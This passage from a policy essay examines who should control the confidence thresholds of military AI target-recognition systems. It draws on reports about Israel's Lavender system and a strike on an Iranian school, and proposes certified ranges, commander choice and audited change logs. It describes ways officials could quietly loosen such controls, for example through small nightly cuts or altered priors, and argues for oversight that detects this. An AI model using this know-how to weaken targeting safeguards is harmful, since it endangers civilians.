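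Human review could have caught some of the added errors. The officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. At that pace, reviewing 37,000 names takes about 206 hours. Two minutes each would take more than 1,200 hours, which an army of Israel's size could easily have staffed, so a lack of analysts doesn't explain why the reviews were so short.

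The Israeli military rejected the account, saying that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and said that its analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definitions. The officers were anonymous, and no outside body has published the rating records that could settle the dispute. Their accounts are still the best available evidence against letting commanders set the threshold, because it was reportedly lowered to produce more targets, not because of new information about the people on the list.

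### A certified range, a commander's choice and a log

Authority over the threshold can be divided according to what each party knows. Engineers measure the curve, and the program office certifies a range of thresholds that independent testers have checked. The commander chooses a setting within that range, and the system logs each change.

In the example of 1,000 objects, the office might certify the settings between 600 and 800 declarations. The commander could then accept a selective risk of 5 percent with 200 deferred cases, or 2 percent with 400. At two minutes a case, analysts would need 6.7 hours to review 200 cases and 13.3 hours to review 400, so a commander with few analysts may have to stay near 800 declarations. The office should also report the error rate among the labels closest to each threshold, because the legal standards apply to individual targets. Here, the error rate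 is 14 percent among the 200 labels that are declared at one setting and deferred at the other.

A useful log entry names the person who changed the threshold and gives the time, the old and new settings, the reason and an expiry time. For example, at 2 a.m., after a report of a launcher nearby, a commander might loosen the "launcher" threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 until 6 a.m. The threshold would then return to 0.90 unless someone renewed the change. As with weapons control status, a subordinate could tighten the threshold within the certified range but would need a superior's approval to loosen it.

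Dividing the decision this way is better than giving all of it to any one of the three. It matches the instruction in Directive 3000.09 that commanders use weapons as tested, and it leaves a record that investigators can check. It also makes responsibility clearer, because the program office answers for the error rate it claims for a setting, and the commander answers for choosing that setting in that place.

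It could still fail in several ways, beginning with the certificate. The Department of Defense warns in its 2025 guidebook for AI-enabled systems that unpredictable outputs and sensitivity to small input changes make it hard to generalize from particular tests. A threshold range certified in the desert may not be valid in snow. In the Air Force test that Simpson described, every threshold below 0.9 would have let the errors through. The certificate should therefore list the conditions it covers and lapse outside them, and analysts should then review every label until someone tests the system on local images.

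Officials under pressure could also widen the range until it no longer restrains anyone. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo to speed the approval of counter-drone weapons. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, and anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Hegseth later issued a corrected copy (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*), so the details may have changed.

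The memo covers only counter-drone systems and doesn't change the rules for using them. Applying its logic to recognizers would still create problems. Requiring a signed explanation is a useful discipline, but an official who must justify only refusals has a reason to approve. Someone would also have to decide whether lowering the threshold is a material change. It should count as one whenever the new threshold is outside the certified range, because lowering it can raise the error rate as much as new software can.

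A commander could also stay within the range and still loosen the system by changing something else. For example, entering a lower friendly share reduces the likelihood ratio needed for "hostile" without changing the cost ratio. Updating the prior honestly is good practice, but a log of thresholds alone would not show whether an update was honest or made for convenience. The log should therefore also record changes to priors, target lists and software versions, along with the evidence for each.

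A commander who lowers a threshold by 0.01 every night for ten nights has lowered it by 0.1, though no single log entry looks alarming. Reviewers should compare the current setting with the original one as well as with the previous day's.

In air defense, nobody can get a superior's approval in the last 20 seconds of an engagement. The commander can instead approve a schedule in advance, with a stricter threshold at long range and a looser one at short range, provided that testers have certified both thresholds and the commander has seen the error rate at the looser one.

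Some errors do not depend on the threshold. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer cite the technology scholar Kevin Baker, who argues that outdated information led Maven to target a school beside an Iranian naval base in 2026, in a strike that killed about 175 people. The site had stopped being part of a Revolutionary Guard compound by 2016. If Baker is right, a recognizer with a perfectly chosen threshold could have identified the building correctly without preventing the strike.

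Deciding who reads the log is the hardest part. In the account of Lavender, the pressure for targets came from above, and if only those superiors had read a log, they would have seen what they had asked for. Someone outside the chain of command has to read it and have the power to suspend a setting. The log could go to the Senate committee's incident repository, if Congress creates it. The Pentagon's operational test office would be a natural reader, and the committee would have it check that these systems work in realistic conditions, but the administration's latest budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds.
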